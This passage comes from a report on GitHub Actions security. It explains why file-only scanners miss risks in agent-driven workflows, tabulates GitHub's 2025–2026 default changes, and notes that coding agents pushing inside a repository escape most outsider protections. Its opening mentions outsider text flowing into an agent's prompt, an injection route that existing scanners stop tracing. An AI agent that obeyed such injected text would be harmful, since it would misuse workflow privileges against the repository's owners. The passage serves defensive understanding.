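These tools are good at finding known patterns. A workflow that pastes an issue's title into a script looks much the same in every repository, and Wiz's tool found the flaw at Snowflake by scanning for that pattern. The tools work less well on workflows that use agents. The existing scanners that Wang and colleagues tried stopped tracing an outsider's text once it entered a prompt.

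A checker that reads only the file also can't determine whether an old organisation still gives job tokens write access by default, which branches a cloud provider will accept for a role, or what a machine in the company's data centre can reach. Because these can differ, two identical files can pass the same check even though one is much more dangerous than the other.

### Defaults and options on GitHub

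GitHub changed the platform repeatedly from December 2025 onwards. In *Towards a secure by default GitHub Actions*, it presented the first changes as a start and said that more restrictions were needed. Some changes apply to everyone, while others protect only those who turn them on:

| Date | Change | Default or optional |
|---|---|---|
| December 8, 2025 | `pull_request_target` takes its workflow from the default branch | Applies to everyone |
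| December 8, 2025 | Environments check the reference on which a run executes | Applies to everyone |
| June 2026 | Runs on pull requests made with a job token wait for approval | Default |
| June 18, 2026 | The checkout step refuses code from forks in privileged runs | Default in new versions, and a workflow's author can switch it off |
| June 18, 2026 | Rules on who and what may start a workflow | Optional |
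| June 26, 2026 | Runs that outsiders can start get read-only access to the default branch's cache | Default |
| July 28, 2026 | GitHub holds suspicious runs in public repositories | Default |
| September 2026 | A setting limits a workflow's access to the cache | Optional |
| December 2, 2026 (scheduled) | Public repositories block `pull_request_target` | Default, and owners can allow it |

A safer default may not reach every workflow. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the safer checkout step would reach older supported versions on July 16. Socket explains that workflows using a general version tag, such as "version 4", would get it automatically, but owners who had pinned an exact version or commit would have to upgrade. Pinning an action to a commit is the standard protection against a moved tag, so some of the most careful owners had to act to get the fix.

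GitHub says the new checkout doesn't protect workflows that start from a comment, or stop downloads from unrelated repositories.

Most of the defaults guard against outside contributors. A coding agent that pushes to a branch inside the repository is treated as an insider, so the cache rule, the safer checkout and the block on `pull_request_target` do little to limit the tests that its push starts. Copilot's runs at least wait for approval, unless an administrator has turned that off. For other agents, the tests' privileges depend on how the owner has configured the workflow file, the environments and the token settings.
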